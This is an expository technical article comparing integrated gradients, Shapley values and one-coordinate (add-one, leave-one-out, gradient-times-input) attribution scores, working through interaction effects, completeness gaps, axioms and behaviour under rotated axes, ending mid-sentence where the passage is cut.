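# One-coordinate-at-a-time approximations to path-integral attribution

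## Path-integral attribution and its one-coordinate approximations

A trained model is a function f that turns many input numbers into an output, such as the probability that a photograph shows a dog. Attribution methods divide that output among the inputs. Each input variable, such as a pixel, a word or the activation of a neuron inside the model, is called a coordinate, and the number a method assigns to it is its attribution score. Researchers use these scores to find faults in models and to check, for example, whether a classifier of retinal photographs responds to the lesions a doctor would point to.

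Dividing an output requires something to compare it with. People usually assign credit or blame to a cause by considering what would have happened without it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, applied this idea by using a baseline b, a reference input that stands for "feature absent". For image models they used a black image, and for text models a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical representation. The quantity to divide is then f(x) − f(b), where x is the actual input.

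Choosing a baseline means assuming what value represents a feature's absence. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a medical model with blood sugar among its inputs. A blood sugar of zero is fatal, so zero is not a neutral baseline even though it looks like one. A patient whose blood sugar was zero would also get a score of exactly zero for it, because the input equals the baseline. Black pixels likewise score zero under a black baseline, even when they make up the body of a whale in the picture. Every score defined below is zero for any feature that equals its baseline value.

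### Integrating along a path

The gradient of f with respect to a coordinate is the rate at which the output changes when that coordinate moves slightly. The gradient at the input alone can be misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the one-variable function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the variable is responsible for the whole change in output from the baseline at x = 0. Researchers call this saturation, and it is common in practice. In the image classifier that *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* examines, the output for the correct class rises early along the path from baseline to image and then barely changes.

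Path methods avoid the problem by collecting gradients all the way from b to x. Let γ(t) be a path with γ(0) = b and γ(1) = x. The score of coordinate i is the path integral

$$\phi_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt .$$

The first factor is the sensitivity of the output to coordinate i at the current point of the path, and the second is how fast coordinate i is changing there.

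These scores always add up to f(x) − f(b), a property known as completeness. If g(t) = f(γ(t)) is the output along the path, then by the chain rule g′(t) is the sum over all coordinates of the products inside the integrals above. Integrating g′ from 0 to 1 therefore gives the sum of the scores. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, it also gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(b). For fixed end points, changing the path can only change how this total is split between the coordinates.

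Integrated gradients (IG) is the path method that takes the straight line, so that all coordinates move together and in proportion:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha .$$

In practice a computer replaces the integral with a Riemann sum, the average of the gradient at m evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx (x_i - b_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big(b + \frac{k}{m}(x-b)\Big).$$

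Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the approximation within 5%, though they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation model, which they described as highly nonlinear. They recommended checking completeness by comparing the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(b), and increasing m if the two disagree. For IG, the completeness gap, defined as the sum of the scores minus [f(x) − f(b)], measures numerical error and shrinks with more computation. The one-coordinate scores below have a completeness gap with a different origin, which more computation does not reduce.

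The 2017 paper's argument for the straight-line path rests mainly on symmetry. If two coordinates are interchangeable in f and have equal values in both input and baseline, they should receive equal scores, and the paper presents IG as the only single-path method that guarantees this. It also claims that only path methods satisfy a short list of axioms that includes completeness. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that this second claim is false as stated. The theorem behind it comes from the economics of cost sharing, where the total cost never falls as demands rise, but a neural network's output can fall as its inputs rise. Adding another axiom repairs the claim. On the first claim, they credit Lerma and Lucas with observing that other workable single paths also satisfy all the axioms, though less simply. IG is therefore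 a well-motivated reference point for judging approximations, but not the only reasonable choice.

### The Shapley value, and its first and last steps

The main alternative is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in cooperative game theory in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among players. Every coordinate starts at its baseline value, and the coordinates switch to their actual values one after another. The Shapley value of coordinate i is the change in output when i switches, averaged over all n! possible orders.

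Moehle, Boyd and Ang (2021), in *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value*, wrote out the case of three coordinates, which has six orders. Coordinate 1 switches first in two of them, while the others are still at the baseline, and last in another two, after the others have switched. In the remaining two it switches second, once after coordinate 2 and once after coordinate 3. With n coordinates, each position in the order likewise has weight 1/n.

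The add-one score is the effect of switching a coordinate first, and the leave-one-out score is the effect of switching it last. *WeightedSHAP* (2022) groups these effects by position and also puts leave-one-out last, but it averages over plausible values of the missing feature instead of inserting a fixed baseline. With only two coordinates, there are no other positions, so the Shapley value is the mean of the two scores.

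Shapley and IG can differ even then. For f = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), x₁ is the smaller coordinate along the straight line, so IG assigns the entire output of 1 to x₁. The Shapley value assigns ½ to each coordinate. Sundararajan and colleagues, who gave the example, called a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

### Three approximate scores on a square

Write (xᵢ, b₋ᵢ) for the input in which coordinate i has its actual value and all others have their baseline values, and (bᵢ, x₋ᵢ) for the reverse. The definitions are:

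$$\text{add-one:}\quad A_i = f(x_i, b_{-i}) - f(b)$$

$$\text{leave-one-out:}\quad L_i = f(x) - f(b_i, x_{-i})$$

$$\text{one-gradient:}\quad G_i(p) = (x_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(p)$$

The add-one and leave-one-out scores are together called the one-coordinate scores. The one-gradient score uses the slope at a single point p instead of a finite move. It is a linear estimate of the add-one score when p = b and of the leave-one-out score when p = x.

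With two coordinates, all of this fits on a square:

```
(b1, x2) ------ top ------ (x1, x2) = x
    |                      /   |
  left        diagonal       right
    |   /                      |
(b1, b2) ---- bottom ----- (x1, b2)
  = b
```

IG follows the rectangle's diagonal from b to x. The bottom and left edges start at b and give the add-one scores of coordinates 1 and 2, respectively. The top and right edges end at x and give their leave-one-out scores. Each score is an exact path integral along its edge, because only one coordinate changes there and integrating the partial derivative with respect to it gives the difference in the function's value between the edge's two corners.

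The two add-one scores need not sum to f(x) − f(b), because their edges both start at b and so don't form a single path from b to x. The same is true of the two leave-one-out scores, whose edges both end at x. The bottom edge followed by the right edge does form such a path, so the changes along it sum to f(x) − f(b), but those changes are the add-one score of coordinate 1 and the leave-one-out score of coordinate 2. The Shapley value satisfies completeness because it averages the changes over the two paths around the square.

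Two small functions show how much the scores can differ. Both have baseline (0, 0), input (1, 1) and a total of 1 to divide between the coordinates. The product x₁x₂ rises from 0 to 1 only if both coordinates change from 0 to 1. It is the running example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026). For x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, changing either coordinate is enough, and the four corner values match an example from Moehle and colleagues. The two coordinates have equal scores in each function, so the table gives one number for both.

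| Score of each coordinate | x₁x₂ (both needed) | x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ (either suffices) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | ½ | ½ |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |
| Add-one | 0 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 |
| One-gradient at b | 0 | 1 |
| One-gradient at x | 1 | 0 |

The add-one scores sum to 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, while the leave-one-out scores sum to 2 and 0. The discrepancy comes from an interaction effect, the part of the output difference that appears only when both coordinates are present. The one-gradient scores agree with the one-coordinate scores here only because both functions are linear along every edge. On the saturating function above, the leave-one-out score is 1, but the one-gradient score at the input is 0.

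### Established methods and why people use them

These scores have many names in the literature. *InstaSHAP* (2025), a paper on additive models and Shapley values, calls the add-one score "leave-one-in", and Moehle and colleagues use "one-at-a-time". *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 explanation methods partly by how they summarise a feature's effect, and calls the two one-coordinate patterns "include individual" and "remove individual".

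Occlusion blanks out a pixel or a patch and records the change in the output, so it is the leave-one-out score with a baseline of zero. Gradient times input is the one-gradient score at x, also with a zero baseline. Sarpong and Commey describe it as IG with a single step, and setting m = 1 in the Riemann sum produces it.

In the classification by Covert and colleagues, "feature ablation" means training a new model without the feature and comparing losses over a whole dataset, and "univariate predictors" are models trained on one feature alone. Both have the one-coordinate form, but they compare different models, while the scores defined above hold one model fixed. "Ablation" also commonly means substituting a baseline value in a fixed model, particularly for neurons, and in that sense it is the leave-one-out score.

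One-coordinate scores have the advantage of needing no gradients. They require only the output at a few chosen inputs, with one extra evaluation per coordinate, so they work for decision trees and for systems that are not machine-learning models. Moehle and colleagues apply them to an investment process whose components a simulator can only switch on or off. IG is undefined in this case because the simulator gives outputs only at the corners of the square, not in its interior.

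A second reason to use a leave-one-out score is that it changes only one coordinate of a real input, which usually keeps the model's inputs close to real ones. The early part of the straight line from a zero baseline can lie far from anything in the training data, and Sarpong and Commey point out that training does not constrain the gradients there. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a similar worry about the mixtures of input and baseline that the Shapley value requires. The add-one score lacks this advantage because its test input is almost entirely baseline. Leave-one-out can lose it too. For example, if two coordinates are always equal in the data, changing one of them creates an input that never occurs.

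The leave-one-out score is also easy to interpret, because it shows how the output would have differed if one element had been removed. Covert and colleagues connect it with John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike except for one circumstance. An IG score has no such simple interpretation. But people often want to know whether an element matters, and removing it alone may not show this. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) describes two internal representations that do the same critical job, when the model needs only one of them. Leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, which is correct about the effect of removing either one alone but badly misleading about whether they matter.

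### Amount, ratio and order

How much these failures matter depends on what someone uses the scores to claim. A claim of amount uses the number itself. Sundararajan and colleagues made one about a chemistry model when they reported that bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs −3%. Such claims rely on completeness, since percentages of a total mean little if the parts add up to something else. A claim of ratio, such as "this word counted twice as much as that one", is weaker. It still holds if every score is too large by the same factor, but not if every score is too large by the same constant. A claim of order is only that one coordinate matters more than another, and it holds under any distortion that leaves the ranking intact. Ratio and order claims are both relative comparisons, because neither relies on the absolute size of the scores.

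Moehle and colleagues give an example from a finance textbook. A benchmark portfolio returned 6.4%. With the manager's choice of countries alone it would have returned 5.2%, with the choice of stocks alone 9.4%, and with both it returned 8.3%. The add-one scores are −1.2 for countries and 3.0 for stocks, and the leave-one-out scores are −1.1 and 3.1. Both methods rank stocks above countries. The stock score is 2.5 times the size of the country score under add-one and about 2.8 times under leave-one-out. The add-one scores sum to 1.8 and the leave-one-out scores to 2.0, while the total difference in return is 1.9 percentage points.

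The interaction in that example is small, and the ranking is not always so reliable. In the min(x₁, x₂) case, both leave-one-out scores equal 1, which agrees with the tie in the Shapley values but not with IG, which gives x₁ all the credit. Whether the ranking is right therefore depends partly on which reference one accepts. Moehle and colleagues also studied a seven-component investment strategy in which one component was a limit on risk. Adding the limit alone to an already cautious benchmark changed nothing, so its add-one score gave it no credit for reducing risk, although its purpose was to restrain the other components once they were active.

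## What one-coordinate scores compute exactly

On the square, each one-coordinate score was an exact path integral along one edge. The same holds with any number of coordinates. Hold every coordinate except i at some setting z₋ᵢ, and move coordinate i from bᵢ to xᵢ. The speed γ′ⱼ(t) is zero for every coordinate j that stays still, so all of those score zero, and by completeness coordinate i receives the whole change in output along this path:

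$$(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b_i+t(x_i-b_i),\,z_{-i}\big)\,dt \;=\; f(x_i,z_{-i})-f(b_i,z_{-i}).$$

With z₋ᵢ = b₋ᵢ the right-hand side is the add-one score, and with z₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ it is the leave-one-out score.

Integrating gradients numerically along such a path therefore approximates a number that two runs of the model give exactly. For the saturating function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2, a Riemann sum gives 0.67 with three steps and 0.8 with five. Subtracting f(0) from f(2) gives the correct value, 1.

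The integration also takes more computation. With m steps per coordinate, it takes nm gradient computations, compared with n + 1 evaluations for the exact add-one scores. IG takes only m gradient computations, because all the coordinates change together along the same line and each gradient computation returns the derivative for every coordinate.

The difference of two outputs exists even where the gradient does not. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the example of max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). IG's path runs along the diagonal, where the function has a crease and its partial derivatives do not exist, so the IG scores do not exist either. The add-one scores are both 1, and the leave-one-out scores are both 0.

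### Independent effects and interaction effects

To compare these scores with IG and with the total, it helps to split f(x) − f(b) into smaller parts. Write v(S) for the output when the coordinates in a set S have their actual values and all others have their baseline values. Then v(∅) = f(b), and v of the full set is f(x). The independent effect of coordinate i is the change it makes alone:

$$J(\{i\}) = v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset).$$

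For two coordinates, the interaction effect is whatever remains of their joint change after subtracting the two independent effects. Larger sets follow the same rule. Take the joint change and subtract the effects of all the smaller sets inside S:

$$J(S) = v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{\emptyset\neq T\subsetneq S} J(T).$$

Moving the sum to the other side shows that v(S) − f(b) is the sum of J(T) over all non-empty sets T within S. For the full set, this becomes

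$$f(x)-f(b)=\sum_{S\neq\emptyset} J(S).$$

Game theorists call J(S) the Harsanyi dividend of S. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) showed that the same numbers appear in statistics as the terms of a functional analysis of variance with a fixed baseline. No other assignment of numbers to sets reproduces every v(S) in this way. There are 2ⁿ − 1 of these effects, far too many to compute for an image, but we can use them to work out exactly what each score contains.

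Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, use a toy model that recognises a study room:

f = 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book.

Each variable is 1 if its object is in the scene and 0 otherwise. The book has an independent effect of 3, and the three objects together have an interaction effect of 2. Every other J(S) is zero, so the desk and lamp, for instance, add nothing without the book.

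Deng and colleagues derive the same decomposition from a Taylor series around b. Each term of the series is a constant times a product of powers, (x₁ − b₁)^κ₁ ⋯ (xₙ − bₙ)^κₙ, where κᵢ is the degree of coordinate i in that term. Setting a coordinate to its baseline value makes every term that contains it zero. So v(S) is f(b) plus the terms whose coordinates all lie in S, and J(S) is the sum of the terms that contain exactly the coordinates in S. A Taylor series cannot represent the kinks in ReLU networks, so for these Deng and colleagues analyze a smooth substitute. The definition of J(S) uses only the function's outputs and holds for any function.

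### How each method weights the effects

The add-one score is v({i}) − v(∅), which is J({i}) and nothing else.

The leave-one-out score for coordinate i is f(x) minus the output with i at its baseline value. The output f(x) is the sum of all J(S), and the other output is the sum of those where S excludes i. The score is therefore the sum of all J(S) where S includes i, each counted in full.

The Shapley value averages over random orders of switching the coordinates. J(S) enters the output when the last member of S switches, and each member is equally likely to be last. Each coordinate in S therefore receives J(S) divided by the number of coordinates in S.

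Deriving the IG scores requires the Taylor terms around b. Let I be the value of one term at x, κᵢ its degree in coordinate i, and K its total degree. At a fraction α of the way from b to x, the term's derivative with respect to xᵢ times (xᵢ − bᵢ) is κᵢα^(K−1)·I. Integrating α^(K−1) from 0 to 1 gives 1/K, so coordinate i receives the fraction κᵢ/K of the term.

| Score of coordinate i | Share of its independent effect | Share of each interaction effect it takes part in |
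|---|---|---|
| Add-one | all | none |
| Leave-one-out | all | all |
| Shapley value | all | an equal share for each member of the set |
| Integrated gradients | all | κᵢ/K of each Taylor term |
| One-gradient at b | only the linear Taylor term | none |
| One-gradient at x | κᵢ times each Taylor term | κᵢ times each Taylor term |

Fumagalli and colleagues call the add-one score, the Shapley value and the leave-one-out score the pure, partial and full effects, because they include interactions to an increasing degree. Deng and colleagues describe gradient times input as keeping only a first-order term, since it treats the model as linear. In an expansion around the baseline b, this is true of the gradient at b, but the gradient at x also includes the higher-order terms, each multiplied by κᵢ.

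In the study-room model, the weights give these scores when all three objects are present:

| | Book | Desk | Lamp | Sum | Completeness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-one | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Leave-one-out | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 | +4 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 5 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 3.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 5 | 0 |

IG and the Shapley value agree here because each object has degree 1 in the interaction term. They give different scores when the degrees differ. In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) work through the example f = x₁ + x₁x₂² with a zero baseline. At the input (1, 1), the independent effect of x₁ and the interaction effect are both 1. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally, so x₁ scores 1.5 and x₂ scores 0.5. IG gives one third of it to x₁ and two thirds to x₂, for scores of 1.33 and 0.67.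 The add-one scores are 1 and 0, and the leave-one-out scores are 2 and 1.

Replacing x₁x₂² with x₁x₂ in this function doesn't change the outputs at the four corners of the square, so the add-one, leave-one-out and Shapley scores all stay the same. But IG changes to 1.5 and 0.5. Therefore, no formula that uses only the corner values can recover IG in general.

IG can also give a higher score to whichever coordinate moved further from its baseline, even when the function is symmetric in the two. For f = x₁²x₂ + x₁x₂² at (2, 1), the two terms equal 4 and 2. IG gives x₁ a score of 3.33 and x₂ a score of 2.67, while the Shapley value gives each 3. x₁ scores higher under IG because it is squared in the larger term. Deng and colleagues see this as a possible bias towards bright pixels, and suggest that the Shapley value may suit image classification better.

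They also tested the formulas on a three-layer network trained on images of handwritten digits. Using only first- and second-order Taylor terms, they predicted the actual leave-one-out scores with an average error of 2.46%, the Shapley values with 1.18% and IG with 0.82%. Their baseline was the input plus a small random perturbation. Low-order terms dominate almost any smooth function over such a short distance, so the test supports the algebra but provides little evidence about how large the higher-order interactions are when the baseline is a black image.

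### The completeness gaps

Adding up the scores now gives the gaps directly. The add-one scores sum to the independent effects alone, so their gap is

$$\sum_i A_i-[f(x)-f(b)] = -\sum_{|S|>1}J(S).$$

The leave-one-out scores count each J(S) once for every member of S, when it should count only once. Their gap is

$$\sum_i L_i-[f(x)-f(b)] = \sum_{|S|>1}(|S|-1)\,J(S).$$

For an interaction between two coordinates, the leave-one-out and add-one gaps have the same size and opposite signs, such as the −0.1 and +0.1 percentage points in the portfolio example. For an interaction among ten coordinates, the leave-one-out gap is nine times the effect, while the add-one gap is still minus the effect. Later sections report measured gaps for trained classifiers.

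If a model has only pairwise interactions, the average of the add-one and leave-one-out scores is exactly the Shapley value. It includes each independent effect in full and half of each pairwise effect. Computing it takes about 2n evaluations, instead of the 2ⁿ generally needed for the exact Shapley value. The shortcut fails when three or more inputs interact jointly. In the study-room model, it gives 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 6 instead of 5.

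Positive and negative interactions can cancel, so the gap can be zero even when interactions are present. For f = x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ with every coordinate equal to 1, the add-one scores are all zero and the leave-one-out scores are 0, 1 and −1. Both sets sum to the true total of zero, but neither matches the Shapley values, which are 0, ½ and −½.

Interactions can also change the sign of a score. Fumagalli and colleagues examined a sentiment model's output for the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". On a scale from −1 to 1, the model scored the sentence 0.81 and the baseline 0.54. The word "but" had a negative add-one score because adding it alone to the baseline lowered the output slightly. Its leave-one-out score was positive because it helped offset "bad" in the full sentence. Its Shapley value was also positive, and its pairwise interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable" were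 strongly positive.

The size of the gap depends on what counts as a coordinate. If the desk and lamp in the study-room model form one coordinate, appearing and disappearing together, the interaction has two members instead of three, and the leave-one-out gap falls from 4 to 2. Occluding image patches instead of pixels has the same effect, because interactions inside a patch become part of the patch's independent effect. The score then belongs to the whole patch, and Deng and colleagues object to giving it to each pixel because it can include interactions that don't involve that pixel.

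### Which axioms survive

The case for IG rests on axioms, and the one-coordinate scores satisfy most of them.

Linearity requires that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. Any score that is a difference of outputs has this property. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) note in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* that for an additive model, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), IG gives coordinate i the score fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(bᵢ). The add-one, leave-one-out and Shapley scores also equal this difference, because an additive model has no interactions.

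Whether a model is additive can depend on the scale of its output, though. Suppose a classifier's log-odds are 2x₁ + 2x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). On the log-odds scale, every method gives each coordinate a score of 2. On the probability scale, the output rises from 0.50 to 0.88 with one coordinate present and to 0.98 with both. The add-one scores are 0.38 each and sum to 0.76, while the leave-one-out scores are 0.10 each and sum to 0.20. The total change in probability is 0.48, so neither set of scores is complete. Choosing between probabilities and log-odds can therefore create or remove a completeness gap for the same classifier.

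Implementation invariance requires that two models with the same outputs for every input receive the same scores, even if their internals differ. One-coordinate scores satisfy this requirement because they depend only on outputs.

A coordinate that f ignores scores zero, as it should, because changing it doesn't change f's output. This guarantee depends on using a fixed baseline value. Some methods instead average over plausible values of the missing coordinates, given the ones that are present. Fumagalli and colleagues tried this on a function that ignored one of its four variables. When the correlation between the variables was 0.9, all four had equally high pure effects, including the ignored one. With a fixed baseline, correlations in the data don't affect the scores, since the formula uses only f, x and b.

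The one-coordinate scores also satisfy symmetry, since swapping two interchangeable coordinates turns one score into the other. They satisfy non-decreasing positivity too. This axiom requires that no score be negative if the output never falls on the way from b to x, and Lundstrom and colleagues added it to repair the uniqueness claim for path methods.

One-coordinate scores satisfy linearity, zero for unused inputs and non-decreasing positivity, but not completeness. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn state that these four conditions together characterise averages of monotone path methods, in which no coordinate ever moves back towards its baseline. Each one-coordinate score is a path integral, but the n scores come from n separate paths.

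One-coordinate scores are more stable than IG when a coordinate's measurement scale changes. Replacing a coordinate by its square, for example, leaves every add-one, leave-one-out and Shapley score unchanged, because the model still gives the same outputs for the same situations. IG scores can change, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other. Writing y for x₂² turns x₁x₂² into x₁y and changes the IG scores at (1, 1) from ⅓ and ⅔ to ½ and ½. IG scores are guaranteed to stay the same only when the change shifts or stretches a coordinate, as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does.

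| Property | Add-one | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Implementation invariance | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Zero for unused inputs | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Symmetry | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Non-decreasing positivity | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Completeness | no | no | yes | yes |
| Unchanged by curved rescaling of one coordinate | yes | yes | yes | no |
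| Same path whatever the axes | no | no | no | yes |

### Rotating the axes

The last row of the table matters most for activations inside a network. Pixels and words are natural units, but a layer's activations form a vector, and many different sets of axes can describe it.

For f = (x₁ + x₂)²/2, the output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 2 at the input (1, 1). When one coordinate is 1 and the other is 0, the output is ½. The add-one scores are therefore ½ each and sum to 1, and the leave-one-out scores are 1½ each and sum to 3. The IG scores are 1 each and sum to 2.

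Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees so that one of them points at the input:

$$u=\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad w=\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

In the new axes, the function is u² and the input is (√2, 0). All three methods give u a score of 2 and w a score of 0, so each method's scores sum to 2. The interaction effect of 1 in the original axes disappears, although only the axes have changed.

The one-coordinate sums change because each set of axes gives different test points. In the original axes these are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which lie off the line between baseline and input. IG uses only points on that line, whatever the rotation. Its score for coordinate i is (xᵢ − bᵢ) times the i-th component of the average gradient along the line. Because that average is a vector, one can compute it once and rotate it into new axes to get the new scores. Rotation changes the individual scores but not their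 sum.

Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a short post from an AI safety organisation, uses this behaviour to argue for IG as a measure of how much each activation in one layer contributes to an activation in a later layer. The post starts from implementation invariance, completeness, zero attribution for unused inputs and linearity, and cites a 2004 result by the economist Eric Friedman that only path methods and their averages satisfy all four. It adds a fifth requirement, that rotating the axes so that one lies along the activation vector should give that axis all the attribution, because the other components are then zero and cannot have influenced anything.

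To show that only the straight line meets the fifth requirement, the post constructs a special function. In simplified form, with a zero baseline, it is

$$h = u\,e^{-zr^2},$$

where u is the distance travelled in the direction of the input, r is the distance from the straight line and z is a positive constant. At the input r is zero, so the total to divide is just the input's length, U. The credit for the input's direction is the integral of e^(−zr²) as u rises from 0 to U. On the straight line r is always zero, and this integral equals U. On any other monotone path the factor is below 1 for part of the way, so the credit falls short of U. By completeness, the remainder goes to directions in which the input has no component at all. Averaging several paths cannot make up the shortfall, since none of them gives more than U.

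The construction works for monotone paths, but the previous step relies on a uniqueness claim that Lundstrom and colleagues showed to be false as stated. The post's list must also include non-decreasing positivity.

The fifth requirement, as the post words it, has a further problem. If you rotate the axes and then recompute the add-one or leave-one-out scores, the input's direction gets full credit, as in the example above, because every other coordinate now equals its baseline value. The same is true of the Shapley value, which the proof excludes only by keeping the path fixed while the axes rotate. The one-coordinate scores were already excluded because they fail completeness, so the argument against them depends on whether completeness is worth having.

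*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024), from Apollo Research, looks for new axes for a network's activations, because single neurons often do not correspond to single meaningful features. This search gave Apollo a practical reason to want scores that behave well under rotation. The method aims for axes along which features in neighbouring layers interact as little as possible, and it measures the interactions with IG. It gave useful results on two small networks, one trained on modular addition and one on images. On two language models, the new features were no easier to interpret than those from a standard method. That result is more about the choice of axes than the choice of score, so it does not settle the argument about IG.

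### Whether completeness is worth wanting

A commenter on the post rejected the argument because completeness "doesn't seem like a property we need/want". The commenter thought that no sensible method achieves it, either here or when dividing up credit in general, including credit for decisions. The commenter also saw no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline, which IG includes in its average.

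The respondent for the post asked whether this scepticism extended to the Shapley value in ordinary coalition games. They defended completeness as a form of normalisation, because scores without any bound hardly seemed to be attributions. They also admitted limited confidence and pointed to the post's title, in which IG is only "a decent attribution method".

Completeness normalises the sum of the scores but does not bound the individual scores. For example, scores of 100 and −99 are complete for a total of 1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a better defence of completeness: it gives a score's size and sign a meaning, so a score of 2 means that the coordinate contributed 2 units of the change from f(b) to f(x).

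The leave-one-out score has a clear meaning even without completeness, however. In the study-room model, removing the book lowers the output by 5, and removing the desk lowers it by 2. The commenter is right about these effects, which don't have to add up to the total. The reply is right about shares, because the error comes only when someone reads the scores that way and concludes that the three objects contributed 9 units to an output of 5.

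Deng and colleagues offer some indirect evidence for completeness. They list it as one of three principles of faithful attribution. The other two are covering nearly all of the Taylor terms and assigning none of an interaction's effect to coordinates outside that interaction. Methods that met all three usually predicted the effect of perturbing the input more accurately and were slightly better on average at locating objects in images. The comparison counts how many principles a method meets, so it cannot show how much of the advantage comes from completeness.

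Apollo Research used IG to tell strong connections from weak ones. This requires the scores to rank connections correctly, which completeness does not guarantee. To combine scores across many data points, the researchers took their root mean square so that positive and negative values would not cancel. They acknowledge in their post that the result is no longer complete.

Another commenter asked whether IG was just slower than setting an activation to its baseline. For a single connection, it is. The replies argued that IG is faster for scoring every connection between two layers of d features each. Removing each connection separately to measure its effect on the model's final loss takes d² runs, while IG takes d gradient computations per step. But if the target is the next layer's activations, as it was in the post, one run with a feature removed gives the change in all d of them, so the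 leave-one-out scores for all d² connections need only d + 1 runs.

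## When the order of scores can be trusted

Apollo Research needed scores that rank connections correctly. Incomplete scores can do this if their errors don't change the order. Whether the errors change the order depends on the function f.

The comparisons below mostly take IG as the reference. "Order" means the order of signed scores, from the most positive to the most negative, and uᵢ is short for xᵢ − bᵢ, the distance that coordinate i moves. Five conditions on f guarantee some agreement:

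| Condition on f | Scores that agree | What agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | add-one, leave-one-out, Shapley, IG | amounts |
| Only products of k different displacements | leave-one-out, Shapley, IG | ratios |
| Homogeneous of degree k around the baseline | one-gradient at x, IG | ratios |
| Increasing function of a weighted sum | add-one, leave-one-out, Shapley, IG | order |
| Coordinate i does at least as well as j in every context | add-one, leave-one-out, Shapley | order of i and j |

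### Conditions that preserve ratios

An additive model has no interactions, so all four methods give it the same scores. But a model trained on additive data may not be exactly additive. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, trained ReLU networks on 10,000 noisy samples from an additive function of five variables, then compared IG with the Shapley value at 100 inputs. The two scores differed for the trained networks, but Feng and colleagues did not consider the differences substantial.

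Now suppose the output difference contains only products of k different displacements:

$$f(x)-f(b)=\sum_{|S|=k}c_S\prod_{i\in S}u_i .$$

When every product has k inputs, the earlier table of weights shows that leave-one-out gives each input in a product the product's full effect, while IG and the Shapley value give each input 1/k of it. Adding up the products that contain i gives Lᵢ = k·IGᵢ. For x₁x₂ + 2x₁x₃, with a zero baseline and every input equal to 1, the leave-one-out scores are 3, 1 and 2, and the IG scores are 1.5, 0.5 and 1. The add-one scores are all zero here, so they don't rank the inputs.

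The order of leave-one-out scores can be trusted only if all the products have the same number of members. Feng and colleagues proved that IG equals the Shapley value for any mixture of such products, but leave-one-out multiplies a pair's effect by two and a triple's by three, which distorts the ratios between them.

Homogeneity gives a similar result for the one-gradient score. A function is homogeneous of degree k around the baseline if multiplying all displacements by t multiplies the output difference by tᵏ. Write g(u) = f(b + u) − f(b), so that g(tu) = tᵏg(u) for every positive t. Differentiating both sides with respect to uᵢ and dividing by t gives

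$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial u_i}(tu)=t^{\,k-1}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial u_i}(u).$$

The gradient along IG's path is therefore the gradient at x times t^(k−1). Integrating t^(k−1) from 0 to 1 gives 1/k, so Gᵢ(x) = k·IGᵢ.

If a ReLU network has no bias terms (the constants that most networks add at each layer), scaling its input by t scales the output of every layer by t. The network is therefore homogeneous of degree 1 around zero, so gradient times input equals IG exactly and requires only one gradient computation. This equality can fail when the network has biases, as it does for the saturating function 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

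Homogeneity does not guarantee that leave-one-out ranks inputs in the same order as IG. The function min(x₁, x₂) is homogeneous of degree 1, so gradient times input matches IG at (1, 3), but leave-one-out gives both inputs the same score.

### Conditions that preserve only order

Many simple classifiers compute a weighted sum of their inputs and pass it through an increasing function h, such as the curve that turns log-odds into a probability. Let cᵢ = wᵢuᵢ be the amount that coordinate i adds to the sum, and let s_b and s_x be the sum at the baseline and at the input. Then

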